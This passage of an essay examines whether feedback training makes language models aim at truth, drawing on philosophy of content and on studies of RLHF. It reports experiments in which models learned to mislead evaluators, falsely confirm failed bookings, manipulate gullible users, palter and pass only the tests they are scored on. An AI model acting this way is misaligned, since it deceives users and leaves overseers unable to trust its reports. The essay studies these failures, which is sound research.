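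They argue that a base model's states don't have this standard. The model's purpose is to match the probabilities of tokens in its training text, and a state is defective only if it makes the match worse. This applies even if the model represents the world in detail. A false picture of the world might be simpler than the true one and predict the text just as well or better, and then it wouldn't be defective. A true picture will probably help in general, but only as a means to predicting the text.

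Feedback training can change the standard because it rewards things other than matching the text, including truthfulness. If training selects states for their contribution to truthful answers, truth becomes part of what those states are for, and they can become beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues think this could also happen in other ways. A camera could make a model's states responsive to what is in front of it. Developers could also train a model on text they had chosen because it was true, though text that merely happened to be true would not be enough.

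People's beliefs ought to be consistent because the world they are about contains no contradictions. Text on the internet contains many, so it would be odd to demand consistency of a base model, whose job is to reproduce the patterns in that text. Once a model's job is to be truthful, the demand applies, because two contradictory beliefs can't both be true. Hofweber and colleagues claim only that inconsistency is a fault in feedback-trained models, not that these models are consistent.

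They also propose a way to measure how strongly a model believes a statement, which they call its credence. The idea is to ask whether the statement is the case and look at the probabilities of the possible replies:

credence = probability of assenting ÷ (probability of assenting + probability of dissenting)

Suppose a model is asked whether Canberra is the capital of Australia. It gives a probability of 0.6 to "yes" and other ways of agreeing, 0.2 to "no" and other ways of disagreeing, and 0.2 to replies that avoid the question. Its credence that Canberra is the capital is 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.2), or 0.75, because the calculation leaves out evasive replies.

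This formula is simple and works for any statement, but it measures belief by what the model would say. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that it won't work for a model that can lie. It is also awkward for studying feedback, because feedback directly changes the probabilities in the formula. If raters reward a model for answering "yes" to a false statement, its credence in that statement goes up by definition, whether the model has learned a false belief or only learned to answer dishonestly.

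### Is a means to prediction enough?

Goldstein and Levinstein see no direct pressure towards truth in either stage of training, but they conclude that language models still represent the world because this helps them predict. They consider theories of representation based on information, causes, structure and function, and use research on models' internal workings to argue that language models meet the main conditions of each. They are less sure that models have minds, since a mind also needs stable dispositions to act, and they find the evidence that models have these inconclusive.

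Coelho Mollo and Millière tentatively argue that representing the world should help a model predict text. Each situation can be described in many ways, so a model can predict text more efficiently by keeping track of the situation than by memorising the descriptions. Their best example is a small model trained only on written records of the board game Othello. It came to represent which squares held the current player's pieces, and when researchers altered that representation, its predicted moves changed to match the altered board. But Othello has fixed rules, and every legal move depends on the board. Most text depends on the world much more loosely, so Coelho Mollo and Millière expect prediction to lead models to represent the world only in limited areas.

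Hofweber and colleagues could accept all of this and still deny that base models have beliefs, since a means to prediction is judged by how well it helps prediction. But a similar argument seems to apply to people. Natural selection favours animals that survive and reproduce, whether or not their beliefs are true. People have many true beliefs largely because it is useful to know where the food and the predators are. Yet few would conclude that a false belief is defective only when it makes someone less likely to survive or reproduce.

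If accuracy can be the standard for a state that originally served another purpose, that standard might already apply to parts of a base model without feedback. If accuracy as a means to something else is never enough, feedback training has a problem too, because it makes accuracy a means to a good score. Hofweber and colleagues could avoid this dilemma if feedback rewarded truth itself, but in RLHF the score comes from raters.

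### Truth, or what raters judge to be true

In the first version of their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière said that the criterion of truthfulness made the standards for a model's outputs depend on the state of the world. Strictly, the standards depend on which answer the raters pick, so training might give the model the function of saying what raters judge to be true. Hofweber and colleagues raise this objection themselves. They note that the real connection may be to what the person giving the feedback believes, and leave the matter for later work.

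The two possible functions agree about most answers. The table shows where they come apart, assuming that raters reward whatever they believe.

| Answer | Raters believe | Reward | An error if the function is to state the truth? | An error if the function is to state what raters judge true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | Canberra | High | No | No |
| Sydney | Canberra | Low | Yes | Yes |
| Sydney | Sydney | High | Yes | No |
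| Canberra | Sydney | Low | No | Yes |

The reward matches the last column in every row. If a state's function is whatever explains why training preserved it, this match is evidence for the less flattering description.

The objection weakens Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument less than Hofweber and colleagues'. What raters believe is also a fact about the world outside the text, so a state that tracks it would still be about something and could still be wrong. Predicting raters' beliefs about capital cities also requires representing capital cities in some form. This is enough to answer Harnad's puzzle, but it doesn't make truth the model's goal. For Hofweber and colleagues, a state that is supposed to match raters' opinion about Australia isn't a belief about Australia, because it wouldn't be defective if it matched raters who were wrong. The objection also weakens their argument about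 consistency, because raters contradict one another, as InstructGPT's contractors did in about a quarter of comparisons. A model that aims to match raters' opinions therefore has an inconsistent target, much like internet text.

Philosophers have argued for decades about a similar problem in animals. A frog snaps at flies, and also at pellets that an experimenter flicks past it. The brain signal that triggers the snap is wrong about a pellet if it means "fly", but right if it means "small dark moving thing". Jerry Fodor argued that natural selection can't determine which of these the signal means. In a pond where nearly every small dark moving thing is a fly, frogs with either signal would catch the same insects and leave the same number of offspring.

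Ruth Millikan bases the signal's meaning on what the signal is used for. Snapping helped the frog's ancestors only when they swallowed food, so the signal means something like "frog food" and is wrong about the pellet. Karen Neander instead bases the meaning on what the frog's visual system can detect. Evolution selected that system for responding to small dark moving things, so the signal means "small dark moving thing", and the frog sees the pellet correctly even though it can't eat it.

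Millikan's approach gives the frog's signal the more useful meaning, but it seems to give a chat model's states the less useful one. A frog gets no food from a pellet, so the difference between flies and pellets affects whether frogs survive. A model, however, gets the full reward for an approved falsehood. Under Neander's approach, the meaning would depend on which features of a question and answer the model's states respond to. Some could be traces of the truth in the training text, while others could be features that usually accompany approval, such as an encyclopedic style.

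A defender of the function argument can reply that the raters' judgements have causes too. If a rater approves of "Canberra" after looking it up in an atlas, part of the explanation for the reward is that Canberra is Australia's capital. Students learn history from teachers who mark their essays, and we don't usually say they have learned only what their teachers believe. Something can also have a function that it rarely performs. Millikan points out that sperm have the function of fertilising an egg even though very few do, because the few that succeed explain why there are more sperm. By the same reasoning, a model could have truth as its function even if some falsehoods were rewarded.

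This reply works only where raters can check the facts, as with capital cities. Where they can't, as with many drug interactions, the truth does little to explain which answers they reward, so it is hard to see how being right could be the model's function. A model might therefore have the function of being right about some subjects and of sounding right about others. Coelho Mollo and Millière move towards this view by restricting their claim to subjects where trainers emphasised accuracy, but the trainers must also have been able to tell which answers were accurate.

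A model's function might instead come from what its developers intended. A ruler printed slightly too short is still for measuring centimetres, because its makers intended it for that. OpenAI told InstructGPT's evaluators what counted as a truthful answer, so perhaps truth is the model's function whatever the raters rewarded. That would explain why people call a model faulty when it invents a date. But the puzzle was whether a model's states could be about the world independently of the people who interpret them, and a function that comes from the makers' intentions still depends on people. Appealing to intentions also explains little about what training did, since a ruler meant to be accurate can still be too short.

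A third response is that we need not worry about exactly which content a state has. Coelho Mollo and Millière call such concerns misguided in a footnote, because they regard theories of representation as scientific theories whose purpose is to explain behaviour. Several recent philosophers take a similarly practical view. According to *The Vehicle Indeterminacy Problem* (Mace, 2025), they treat the pattern of activity that carries a content as real and the content itself more as a matter of convenience. Mace objects that scientists have no clear measure of when two patterns are the same, so the same problem arises for the patterns.

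The practical view is reasonable for frogs, since a biologist can explain what a frog does at a pond with either description. It is much less reasonable for chat models, because "says what is true" and "says what raters judge to be true" predict different answers to the questions raters get wrong, which are exactly the ones where people need help. Christiano and colleagues draw much the same contrast in engineering terms, between a direct translator and a human simulator. Even someone who doesn't care which description is ultimately correct needs to know which one predicts the model's behaviour.

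There may also be more than two candidates. In their blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that models could have partly "alien" contents, which track whatever matters for prediction or reward without matching human concepts. A state might track a mixture of how often a claim appears in text, how easily a rater could check it and how confident such claims usually sound. This mixture would agree with the truth on most questions and with the raters on most others, without representing either. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that a good theory of content should help to predict what happens when researchers intervene on a state. For example, if altering a state changed a model's answers only where raters would notice, that would count against saying that the state represents the truth.

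### Bullshit

Other philosophers deny that truth is a standard for chat models at all. In *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) use "bullshit" in the sense Harry Frankfurt gave it in a 1986 essay. A liar has to pay attention to the truth in order to hide it, whereas a bullshitter doesn't care whether a statement is true as long as it serves some other purpose. Frankfurt's example is a Fourth of July speaker who talks grandly about the Founding Fathers because he wants the audience to think of him as a patriot, not because he wants to mislead them about American history.

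Hicks, Humphries and Slater distinguish soft bullshit, which requires only indifference to the truth, from hard bullshit, which also requires an intention to mislead the audience about what the speaker is doing. They argue that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit, because its makers designed it to produce convincing, human-like text and not to convey truths. Whether it also produces hard bullshit depends on whether it has intentions, or whether its function of imitating human speech is close enough to an intention. They object to the word "hallucination" because it suggests that the model normally perceives the world and occasionally goes wrong. On their view, the same process produces both true and false outputs, and it isn't designed to convey truths.

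Hicks, Humphries and Slater are right about the shared process, but "indifferent" is ambiguous. If it means that a machine has no concerns, it applies equally to ChatGPT and to a thermometer, whose readings nobody calls bullshit. If it means that the facts make no difference to the model's output, it is false of many answers. If Sydney had become Australia's capital, the training text would have reflected that, and so would the model's answer. The accusation is most plausible when it means that nothing in the model's design or training gives truth any weight, but whether that is so depends on the same dispute about function. Their account of how ChatGPT works focuses on next-word prediction, so it doesn't answer the claim that feedback adds a new function.

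Feedback could also make the charge of bullshitting more accurate. A base model makes false statements because it imitates people who were mistaken, lying or writing fiction, not because it has an audience to impress. Training on approval, at least where raters don't check the facts, selects words for their effect on listeners, much as Frankfurt's bullshitter does. Researchers have since tried to measure the result with a "bullshit index".

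Fisher (2024) gives a more qualified answer in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*. She says that a language model bullshits when it answers a request for facts with a statement it hasn't first assessed for truth. Models can do this, and when they do they are worse than merely unreliable, because they treat truth as irrelevant in a conversation that was supposed to be about it. But models with suitable guardrails can avoid it, so, as with people, whether a model bullshits depends on the individual speaker.

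An advantage of Fisher's account is that developers could act on it. On this account, whether an answer is bullshit depends on what happens before it is given, whereas a reward normally depends only on the answer. Feedback would help if it led a model to check its claims or to say "I don't know" when it couldn't check them. But it is hard to decide what counts as assessing a claim for truth. A model that answers twice and abstains if the answers differ, as in Kalai and colleagues' experiment, has checked whether its answers are consistent, but both could be wrong. A model that looks up a source has done more, but it still has to choose a reliable one.

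### Rewards that don't depend on opinion

The case for truth as a function is better with a checkable reward than with raters, and removing the raters may help answer the main objection. If a program scores the answers to arithmetic problems against a correct key, a model never gets a reward for an answer that is false but appealing. The key lists 12 because 12 is the answer, so the truth of the answer explains the reward every time, even if someone insists that the model's function is only to match the key. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept this reasoning, and so could Hofweber and colleagues.

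Whether feedback makes truth a goal depends largely on where the answer key comes from. If people write the answers to a history quiz from memory, the key records their judgement, just as ratings would, and a model will learn their mistakes. A rain forecast that a program scores after the event is a better case, because the score depends on whether it rained. Rewards for predicting the next words of an ordinary text, as in *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, are a weaker case. On Hofweber and colleagues' argument, these rewards still hold the model's states to the standard of matching text, exactly as pretraining does.

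The frog's problem still arises here. Suppose a program rewards a model for writing code that passes ten tests. The model can earn the reward by solving the general problem or by writing code that recognises those ten tests and returns the expected results. If both approaches earn the same rewards throughout training, the history of rewards doesn't determine which is the model's function. More varied tests make it less plausible that the function is just to recognise particular tests, much as a pond full of pellets would favour frogs that could tell pellets from flies.

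These functions are also limited to what the checker examines. A reward for the final answer to an equation doesn't depend on whether the explanation above it is true, and it has no bearing on what the model tells a user about a medicine. Training a model to act in the world has the same limit. Coelho Mollo and Millière give the example of recent robot-control models, whose training combines images, language and movement. Some of these models' internal states survive training because they help the robot bring about the right result, and such states are plausibly about the objects the robot handles. But as Coelho Mollo and Millière noted in 2023, a statement succeeds by fitting the world, while a goal succeeds when someone changes the world to fit it. Training a robot to fetch an apple teaches it to keep track of the apple, but doesn't teach it to tell people truthfully where the apple is.

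## Experiments in which the reward is human approval

An experiment on approval needs questions that raters often get wrong but researchers can check. Researchers usually train a model on approval, then measure both how much raters approve of its answers and how accurate those answers are. If approval rises but accuracy doesn't, the model has learned to win approval in ways other than being right.

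### What raters prefer when the user is wrong

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), by Sharma, Tong and colleagues, looked for a cause of sycophancy in the ratings. GPT-4 described 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data using 23 features, such as whether an answer was truthful and whether it matched the user's beliefs. A statistical model then estimated how much each feature raised the chance that a rater picked an answer, with the other features held equal. Raters were more likely to pick answers that matched the user's beliefs, and also more likely to pick truthful ones.

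If the user is right, an answer can be true and also agree with the user. If the user thinks that Sydney is the capital of Australia, an answer can't do both. Which answer is preferred then depends on how strongly truth and agreement each affect approval, and on the answers' other qualities, including how well they are written. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) summarises the findings as showing that people and reward models often preferred well-written sycophantic answers.

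A preference for agreement could be harmless, because agreeing with a user who is right is not a fault. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) tested this at Meta on three sets of human ratings: Anthropic's data; data from Chatbot Arena, a website where the public votes between two models' answers; and Community Alignment, which came from annotators in five countries. A Google model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, graded how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement.

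| Ratings | Preferred answer agreed more (%) | Both agreed equally (%) | Preferred answer agreed less (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35.5 | 39.6 | 24.9 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4 | 51.8 | 19.8 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8 | 69.8 | 14.3 |

The preference for agreement was modest overall, and often strong where agreement was appropriate. But when users made moral or interpersonal claims that the grader judged invalid, the gap between "more" and "less" was 23.4 points in favour of agreement on Chatbot Arena, 3.4 points in favour in Anthropic's data, and 2.3 points against in Community Alignment. The preference evidently depends a great deal on who does the rating and what the developer asks of them.

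Bhattacharjee and colleagues rightly think these figures weaken the simple explanation that human feedback teaches models to flatter because people like agreement, but a weak preference in the data can still have a large effect after training. Excluding ties, Anthropic's raters picked the more agreeable answer 59 per cent of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of about 0.35 under the Bradley–Terry formula. If agreement were the only difference between two answers, training with a KL penalty of β = 0.1 could multiply the odds of the more agreeable one by about 35. For Community Alignment, the same calculation gives a factor of 2.7. Real answers differ in many other ways, so no model's odds would change by exactly these amounts. The audit can't show how much they would change, because Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train a model on the ratings.

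### Raters with three minutes

For *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained models and then paid people to judge the results. In a reading task, Llama-2-7B, a small model from Meta, had to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for its choice. They trained it against either a general reward model, trained on Chatbot Arena votes, or a task-specific one, trained on people's judgements of similar arguments.

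In a programming task, a small DeepSeek model earned a reward for each program it wrote that passed the two simplest available tests. There weren't enough human judgements of programs to train a reward model, but a pilot study had shown that people usually tried two or three simple tests of their own. The reward therefore approximates human checking but doesn't record anyone's approval.

The evaluators were 35 experienced readers and 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering. The readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage, while the students had ten minutes and could run the programs. None of the evaluators knew whether an answer came from the model before or after feedback training. The last column of the table covers only questions that both versions got wrong.

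| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' judgements that were wrong (%) | Wrong answers that evaluators approved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 46.7 → 70.2 |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9 → 58.5 | 41.0 → 65.1 |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3 → 45.7 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

The models' answers were hardly more often correct than before training. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators were wrong on 58.5 per cent of questions, which is worse than guessing at random. Carelessness doesn't explain these errors, because the evaluators earned more for correct judgements, used the full three minutes in both conditions, and spent slightly longer on the programs written after training.

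Feedback training changed the answers themselves. Before it, arguments for wrong answers were often easy to spot. One, for example, began by defending answer A and ended by defending B. Afterwards the arguments were more consistent, and their invented evidence looked more authoritative. One evaluator gave an argument's made-up statistics as a reason for agreeing with it. Wrong programs became more tangled, with fewer of the small named functions that help a reader find a mistake. Some passed all of the three to five tests that an evaluator wrote.

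Wen and colleagues also trained models with correctness as the reward. These models became more accurate, and when they were wrong, they misled people far less often. This makes it unlikely that reinforcement learning by itself produces convincing errors. The models trained for human approval became more misleading because wrong answers could earn the reward.

Most people can't read a passage of about 5,000 tokens in three minutes, so the reading task mainly tests approval from people who can check very little. Wen and colleagues didn't vary the time limit or the evaluators' skill, so their results don't show how much checking would have been enough. Hurried ratings during training can't fully explain the results, though, because the people whose judgements trained the task-specific reward model had no time limit.

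### Thumbs-up from simulated users

Users give thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings for free, so developers don't have to pay raters for them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied the effects of training a model on this kind of feedback. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already been through safety training, and used other language models to play the users and rate its replies. They trained it with KTO, a relative of DPO that learns from single answers marked good or bad instead of from pairs of answers. After each round of training, the updated model held new conversations and received new ratings.

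One of the four settings tests truthfulness directly. The user asks the model to book something, such as a flight. The model calls a booking tool, the tool returns an error, and the user sees neither the call nor the error. Simulated users tended to react badly when told of an error, and over a few rounds of training the model stopped reporting errors and began saying that the booking had succeeded. In a setting about politics, the model came to agree strongly with whatever view the question implied, however extreme. In a therapy-like setting, it encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or steal.

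At first, every simulated user in the therapy setting rewarded such encouragement. Williams and colleagues then reduced the share who did so to 2 per cent and gave those users background details suggesting that they were gullible or dependent. The model learned to encourage the 2 per cent and to give everyone else ordinary advice. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model, because an average over many prompts misses behaviour that depends on a few personal details. Paid raters are safer in this respect, because a model usually has no information about which rater will judge its answer and so can only learn what works on raters in general.

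The attempted remedies had mixed results. Mixing in ordinary safety examples, up to three-quarters of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful advice, but it improved the model's scores on the standard tests, which could give a developer false confidence. In another attempt, GPT-4o-mini screened the conversations before training and discarded those it judged harmful, which often helped. In the booking setting, this stopped the false confirmations, but the model then learned to avoid having to deliver a booking by talking users out of it, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

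These experiments show what training does when falsehoods are rewarded, even if only a few are. The effect also appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which had 27 billion parameters. The experiments don't measure how often real people reward falsehoods. Williams and colleagues wrote the instructions for the simulated users, and they describe one of the four settings as unrealistic.

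### A chatbot that sells televisions

Williams and colleagues' model received the error message, but its replies to users didn't match it. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used an online shop to measure in detail this kind of mismatch between the information a model has and its statements. The title uses "bullshit" in Frankfurt's sense.

A customer saw three products and their prices. The chatbot also had a table with eight features of each product, which the customer couldn't see, so the customer had to ask about the feature they needed, such as 8K resolution on a television. The chatbots were Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, which the same team had trained for an earlier paper, *RLHS* (2025). A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer. It talked to the chatbot, chose a product or none, and compared the service with that of another chatbot. Each chatbot trained on 10,000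 of these comparisons. The simulated customer made each comparison before finding out whether the product had the feature, so the training rewarded immediate satisfaction.

One customer wanted an OLED television. The chatbot's table listed one set as LED and didn't give the screen type of the other two. Before the training, Llama-2-7b's answer included both facts. Afterwards, its answer was that the other two sets "could potentially deliver superior picture quality", and it omitted that their screen type was unknown.

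To measure the change, Liang and colleagues took the cheapest product in each of 1,200 scenarios, because customers would most like that one to be suitable. They made three versions of the chatbot's table, with the feature present, absent or not stated. Another language model then sorted the chatbot's statements about the feature. The results table compares Llama-3-8b before and after training on approval.

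| Chatbot's information | Says the feature is present (%) | Says it is uncertain (%) | Says it is absent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5 → 97.8 | 8.8 → 1.0 | 3.7 → 1.2 |
| Not stated | 20.9 → 84.5 | 62.3 → 9.7 | 16.8 → 5.8 |
| Absent | 11.8 → 67.9 | 26.3 → 6.3 | 61.9 → 25.8 |

The three versions were equally common, so 33 per cent of the products had the feature according to the table. Among products that received a positive answer, the share was 73 per cent before the training and 39 per cent afterwards, so a customer could then learn very little from a positive answer. Llama-2-7b changed in much the same way. Its rate of false positive answers rose from 22.3 to 79.1 per cent where the feature was not stated and from 18.8 to 70.9 per cent where it was absent.

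Liang and colleagues summarise the link between fact and claim with Cramér's V, which is 0 when two sets of categories are unrelated and 1 when each fully determines the other. For Llama-3-8b, it fell from 0.575 before the training to 0.269 after it. The chatbot always had the table in its prompt, so missing information can't explain why it said products had features that the table marked as absent. When the table didn't include the information, the chatbot could have said so, as it usually had before the training.

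### The bullshit index

A wrong claim can be an honest mistake, so Liang and colleagues also compared the model's claims with its own estimates of what was true. They asked it a multiple-choice question about each statement and took the probability it gave to the answer "true" as its belief. The bullshit index is

index = 1 − |r|

where r is the correlation between the beliefs and the claims, with a claim counted as 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". In full,

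r = (average belief where the claim is yes − average belief where it is no) ÷ standard deviation of the beliefs × √(q × (1 − q))

and q is the share of claims that are "yes".

Suppose a customer asks whether each of four televisions has 8K resolution, and the model believes they do with probabilities 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. The table shows four ways it might answer.

| Belief | Sincere | Overclaiming | Unrelated to belief | Reversed |
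|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 0.7 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 0.3 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| 0.1 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Correlation | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0 | −0.95 |
| Index | 0.05 | 0.27 | 1 | 0.05 |

For the sincere answers, the average belief is 0.8 where the claim is "yes" and 0.2 where it is "no". The standard deviation is 0.316 and half the claims are "yes", so r is 0.6 ÷ 0.316 × 0.5, or 0.95. The reversed answers get the same index because, as Frankfurt pointed out, a liar has to keep track of the truth too. A low index therefore can't distinguish honesty from lying without the sign of the correlation. It doesn't prove accuracy either, since a model that sincerely states false beliefs also gets a low index.

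Training on approval raised the index by 0.285 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355). Liang and colleagues interpret this as growing indifference to truth, but the model may only have started answering "yes" at a lower level of belief. In the second column of the example, that change alone raises the index from 0.05 to 0.27, even though the model still answers "yes" only for the televisions most likely to have the feature. The customer gets worse information under either interpretation, but under the second the model's claims still depend on the evidence. The index is also undefined for a model that answers "yes" to everything, because there are no "no" claims to compare.

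It needs beliefs that vary, too. Liang and colleagues report indices of 0.952 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.987 for GPT-4o, which look alarming. But they calculated these only from scenarios in which the product had a known drawback, so the truth was always unfavourable and there was little variation for the claims to follow. (The paper prints a correlation of −0.48 beside the 0.952, where the formula requires −0.048 or its positive equivalent. The other correlations in that table are also ten times too large, which suggests a misplaced decimal point.)

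The index also shares a weakness with Hofweber and colleagues' credence, because feedback training can change the probabilities it treats as beliefs. If the training had also made the model more likely to choose "true" in the multiple-choice question, its measured beliefs would have risen along with its claims, and the index would have missed part of the damage. The shop results don't depend on this measure, because Cramér's V compares the claims directly with the chatbot's table.

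### Misleading without a false statement

Liang and colleagues also used a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, to look for four kinds of misleading language. All four became more common in the shop experiment after training on approval. Vague qualifiers ("weasel words") rose by 26.8 points, empty rhetoric by 39.8, and claims without evidence by 55.6. Paltering rose the most, by 57.8 points. It means using true statements to mislead, as when a fund manager mentions strong past returns but not the high risk.

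They then estimated how much each of the four kinds harmed the customer. A purchase scored −1 if the product lacked the required feature. Otherwise, it scored the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so the best possible score was 1. Buying nothing scored 0. Paltering was associated with a loss of 0.49 before the training and 0.89 afterwards, while the loss associated with unverified claims stayed between 0.5 and 0.6. Paltering was therefore the most harmful of the four after the training, and a test that only counts false statements would miss it because paltering misleads with true ones.

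These categories are harder to judge than whether a television has 8K resolution. When Liang and colleagues asked people to apply them, agreement was only slightly better than chance (between 0.03 and 0.18 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). The judge model matched the majority of people in 70 to 90 per cent of cases, and in every case where at least 80 per cent of them agreed. The figures are probably good enough to show the direction of the change, but I wouldn't

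 rely on their exact size.

Both models are small, and the reward did not penalize sales made through false claims. The effect was also much weaker outside the shopping setting. The four categories rose by 8 to 10 points in 2,400 scenarios covering 100 kinds of assistant, and by 4 to 10 points on political questions.

### Approval, or the examples that come before it

Comparing a model before and after RLHF can mislead if RLHF includes supervised fine-tuning. *More RLHF, More Trust?* (Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju, 2024) therefore tested models at each stage. It used three Pythia models (1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters) and Llama-7B. Each model first learned to imitate the answers that raters had preferred in about 100,000 of Anthropic's comparisons, and was then trained on the comparisons themselves with PPO or DPO.

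| Measure | Average change over both stages |
|---|---|
| Recognising immoral acts | 31% better |
| Toxic language | Almost none |
| Leaking private information | 12% more |
| Truthfulness | 25% lower |
| Agreeing with stereotypes | 150% more |

Truthfulness, measured by accuracy on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, fell in all the models, though the paper also calls the fall slight. InstructGPT had improved on TruthfulQA after feedback training, but its raters had instructions about truthfulness, its largest version was far bigger than these models, and it wrote its own answers instead of choosing from a list. The models got better at moral judgements without becoming more truthful, so a developer can't assume that general preference data improves every kind of trustworthiness.

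Most of the fall in truthfulness and most of the rise in agreement with stereotypes came from supervised fine-tuning, before the models were rewarded for approval. Li and colleagues attribute the rise in agreement with stereotypes to a general tendency to agree with the user. But the fine-tuning examples were the answers that raters had liked best, so the models were already learning to imitate what people approved of.

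Yang and colleagues found a similar pattern in three families of open models whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. One of their tests comes close to measuring truthfulness. After the model answered a question in mathematics or medicine, a simulated user objected, and they counted how often the model changed a right answer to a wrong one.

| Right answers abandoned (%) | Base model | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Final model |
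|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |

Preference training reduced the problem in two families and slightly increased it in the third. Yang and colleagues also tested agreement with users' opinions and flattery in personal advice. Preference training raised sycophancy in four of the nine combinations of model and test, by 4.2 points on average. The largest increase in OLMo 3's agreement with opinions, 11.7 points, came from a later training stage that used checkable rewards.

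This is good evidence that approval doesn't cause all sycophancy, which fits Li and colleagues' results, but it is weaker evidence that approval is harmless. The preference training in these families used DPO or a similar method on pairs of answers collected beforehand, so the results don't show what long training against a reward model would do. In all three families, the preferred answers also scored higher than the rejected ones on an internal pattern that Yang and colleagues associate with sycophancy. Larger commercial models, which had themselves been through preference training, wrote many of the examples for supervised fine-tuning, so some of the sycophancy in those examples may have come indirectly from approval.

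Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO, varying only the reward. The reward came from a model judge with written criteria for 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony. For each value, one version of the judge rewarded it and another rewarded its opposite. A model had also written the criteria, and some of them rewarded agreement outright. Those for social harmony favoured avoiding corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9 per cent in models rewarded for a value and 36.9 per cent in models rewarded for its opposite, and the difference was in the same direction for all 20 values.

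That three-point difference is small, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues had picked the 20 values because they were likely to produce it. With 20 random values, the differences were in both directions. But the three-point difference had grown steadily from 0.3 points at step 10, so longer training might have widened it. By comparison, putting a short profile of the user before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of seven points in 14 existing models, without any further training.

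These experiments show that training on approval can make a model less truthful when raters can't check its answers, and that changing the reward can prevent this. They can't show how large the effect is in a commercial chat model, so a percentage from a simulated shop is not an estimate of how often ChatGPT misleads its users. Companies train much larger models and combine ratings with checkable rewards, written principles and examples, in proportions they rarely publish. Their raters may also have more time and better instructions than Wen and colleagues' evaluators. These precautions don't always work, as OpenAI found when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025.

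### Rating answers after the consequences

The customers in the shop rated the service before they knew what they had bought. In *RLHS*, Liang and colleagues instead asked for the rating afterwards. Waiting for real consequences would be slow and sometimes dangerous, so they used a language model to simulate them. The simulated customer decides what to buy, learns whether the product has the required feature, and then compares the two chatbots.

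The scoring of purchases shows why this should help. Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, but none of those on sale has it. If the chatbot says that the cheapest one does, the customer buys it expecting a benefit of 1. If the chatbot tells the truth, the customer buys nothing and expects 0. A rating given at that point favours the false answer. Once the customer has seen the picture, the false answer is worth −1 and the true one is still worth 0, so a rating given then favours the true answer.

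A chatbot's words can change what a customer expects but not what the television does. This holds even if the simulation is sometimes wrong, as long as it doesn't take the chatbot's statements into account. A mistaken simulation could still reward a false answer, but the chatbot couldn't cause the mistake by choosing more persuasive words.

When Llama-2-7b was trained on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose but the benefit to simulated customers fell below zero. When it was trained on ratings given after the outcome, both rose. Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of Llama-3-8b on 200 people, who had to shop for products with specified features.

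| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit to the customer (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Before they learned the outcome, people were almost equally satisfied with the two chatbots. A company that collected only immediate ratings would have had no reason to prefer the chatbot that served its customers better. The study also partly addresses the objection that the shop's customers were all simulated, since it used real people. However, they chose from fixed questions, read replies prepared in advance, and weren't spending their own money on televisions.

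Some of the improvement carried over to other subjects. On hallucination tests unrelated to shopping, the original Llama-3-8b scored 0.44, the version trained on immediate ratings 0.43, and the version trained on later ratings 0.50. The 0.01 drop is too small to show that immediate ratings did general harm, but the 0.06 gain is encouraging for a model trained only on shopping conversations.

Ratings after the outcome work only if the outcome reveals the error. In the study with people, those who bought nothing learned nothing more, so a chatbot that falsely told them no product was suitable could escape a bad rating. Williams and colleagues' booking model avoided bad ratings in much the same way, by talking users out of their trips. The simulation also needs the relevant facts, which the shop experiment supplied in a table. If a user asks whether two medicines are safe together, the harm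 might take years to appear, and a simulator that lacks information about the interaction would report that the patient was fine.

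## Experiments in which the reward is checked against facts

In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023), Katherine Tian, Eric Mitchell and colleagues replaced the human rater with an automatic fact check. A program split each version of a model's text into claims, checked them, and marked the better-supported version as preferred. The model was then trained on these preferences much as it would have been on a person's. In *EvidenceRL* (2026), Tamo, Lu and colleagues report that such automatic scores worked better than human-labelled rewards. Several groups have since built fact checks directly into reinforcement learning.

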